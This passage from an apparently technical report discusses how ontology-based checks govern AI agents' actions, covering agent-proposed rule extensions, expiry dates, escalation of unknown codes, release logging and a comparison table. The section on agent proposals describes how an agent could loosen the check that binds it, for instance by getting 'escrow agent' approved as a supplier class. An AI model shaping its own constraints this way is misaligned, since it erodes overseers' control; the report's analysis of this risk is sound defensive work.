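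It is harder to say whether an ontology written by a language model would make a good action check. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) used different ontologies to check agents' answers to questions about a protein database. For all six language models with enough correct answers to compare, the ontology curated by people caught more of the wrong answers than the ontologies generated by language models or derived from the data, but it also rejected more of the correct ones. A company that replaced a curated ontology with a generated one might therefore get fewer complaints about wrongly blocked actions but let through more actions that should be refused.

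### When agents propose changes to their own rules

Tuan and Sanyal propose letting agents extend the ontology from their own experience. An agent notes concepts that the ontology doesn't contain, and the system proposes an extension when the same concept keeps coming up. Experts approve or reject each proposal, and the system merges approved extensions and records where they came from. Tuan and Sanyal haven't built this system, so there are no results to judge it by.

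Letting agents propose changes to the model is attractive because it is fast. An agent that handles thousands of invoices will meet a new kind of supplier long before anyone schedules a review. Staff already do something similar when they ask for a change to a rule that blocks their work, and a person still makes the final decision.

But the agent would be influencing the rules that bind it. Suppose the check keeps holding payments to escrow agents (firms that keep money until a deal is complete) because the model has no class for them. The agent proposes adding "escrow agent" as a kind of approved supplier. The definition may be accurate, and a busy expert may approve it without considering that it allows payments to every escrow agent. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to escape the check.

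The proposals would also tend to make the check more permissive, even if each one were correct. Suppose gaps in the model cause 20 false refusals and 20 missed refusals a month. The agent notices the false refusals because they stop its payments, but the missed refusals look like ordinary successes. If it proposes a correct fix for each problem it notices, and experts approve them all, the false refusals disappear and the missed ones remain.

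The other weakness is that agents notice unknown terms more readily than known terms whose meaning has changed. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed test requires the terms in an output to be defined in the ontology. An undefined term such as "escrow agent" fails immediately, but "sanctioned party" passes even if the law has changed since someone wrote its definition. The varenicline nasal spray would also have passed, because its ingredient was already on the hospital's list.

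Some signs of a changed or overly broad class show up in data. McLaughlin and colleagues gave their agents a query that finds genetic studies whose reported trait doesn't match the name of the class used to label it. Such mismatches can reveal where curators had to use a vague class. For example, "blood metabolite level" labels 4,494 studies because more specific classes were missing. A payments company could similarly list suppliers whose recent invoices don't fit their class. But somebody has to check legal definitions against the law on a schedule, whether or not an agent has noticed anything.

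A company that lets agents propose changes could reduce the bias by showing the reviewer which past verdicts each proposal would have changed, and by requiring a second person to approve any change that allows more actions. It could also have people examine a random sample of the payments that the check allowed, since nobody else will report the ones allowed by mistake. These steps take time, which reduces the saving from letting agents make proposals.

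### Measures while the check is running

Parts of a company's model will always be out of date, however well the company maintains it. The running check can limit the damage in three ways, though there seem to be no studies of how well any of them works.

#### Expiry dates

The company can give each statement a date by which someone must confirm it. The check should hold or escalate any action that depends on an expired statement. It must not drop the statement, because dropping a prohibition would let the agent do what was prohibited.

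The right interval depends on how fast the statement tends to change. If a statement changes at random at a rate of $r$ times a year, the chance that it has changed since the last confirmation stays below $p$ for a period of

$$g = \frac{-\ln(1 - p)}{r}$$

Suppose 10% of suppliers change owners each year, so that $r$ is about 0.1, and the company accepts a 2% chance that any given record is wrong. Each ownership record then expires after about 74 days, so 5,000 suppliers require almost 25,000 confirmations a year. The company can avoid most of this work by confirming a record only when a payment is due, though this delays some payments. A class definition that changes once in a hundred years on average would need confirming only every two years.

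An expiry date for a statement is different from one for a stored copy of the model. Tuan and Sanyal's platform keeps a copy of its ontology in memory for 300 seconds before fetching it again. This limits how long the copy can lag behind the ontology, but it doesn't correct errors in the ontology itself.

#### Escalating unknown codes

The check can send an action to a person when it finds a code that its model lacks or has retired, instead of treating the code as belonging to no class. A company that refuses actions by default already gets much of this protection, but escalation also alerts someone to the gap in the model. Escalation works well when another system has installed a newer release. It doesn't help when the model still contains the code but the code's meaning has changed. More gaps also mean more actions to review and a greater risk that reviewers stop reading closely.

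#### Recording the release

For each verdict, the company can log the version of the rule and the facts the check used, along with the release. Tuan and Sanyal's platform already has part of what this requires, a store of events that nobody can alter afterwards. The log doesn't prevent wrong decisions, but it helps the company find them later. The company also has to keep the old releases, including any ontologies they import, because a release number is little use if the publisher has removed the file. Storage is cheap, so this is probably the least expensive measure here, and it complements pinning a release.

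### Which faults each method addresses

| Method | Category drift | Late revision | Versioning failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent codes | Stop editors from changing a meaning under the same code, but not changes in membership | No effect | Prevent reused and changed codes, but rules can still break when a code is retired |
| Ripple-down rules and stored cases | Correct an error after someone notices it | Make each correction quicker and safer | Expose a broken rule if a stored case depends on it |
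| Comparing entailments | Shows which value sets a release changes | No effect | Finds many broken rules before installation |
| Predicting change | May suggest where to look | May help to order the reviews | No effect |
| Expert panel's practices for alerts | Monitoring may reveal some cases | Assign responsibility for updates | Testing and deployment practices may prevent some |
| Drafts by language models | Can help if someone asks about a particular class | Shorten the writing, but not necessarily the review | Little effect, and may add duplicates |
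| Proposals from working agents | Mostly miss it | Find missing classes early, mainly those that block the agent | Can report codes missing from the installed release |
| Expiry dates | Force someone to recheck the class | Limit how long an unconfirmed statement stays in use | Little effect |
| Escalating unknown codes | No effect | Catches new things that the model lacks | Catches codes from newer releases and retired codes |
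| Recording the release | Helps to find affected decisions afterwards | Helps to find affected decisions afterwards | Shows which release each decision used |
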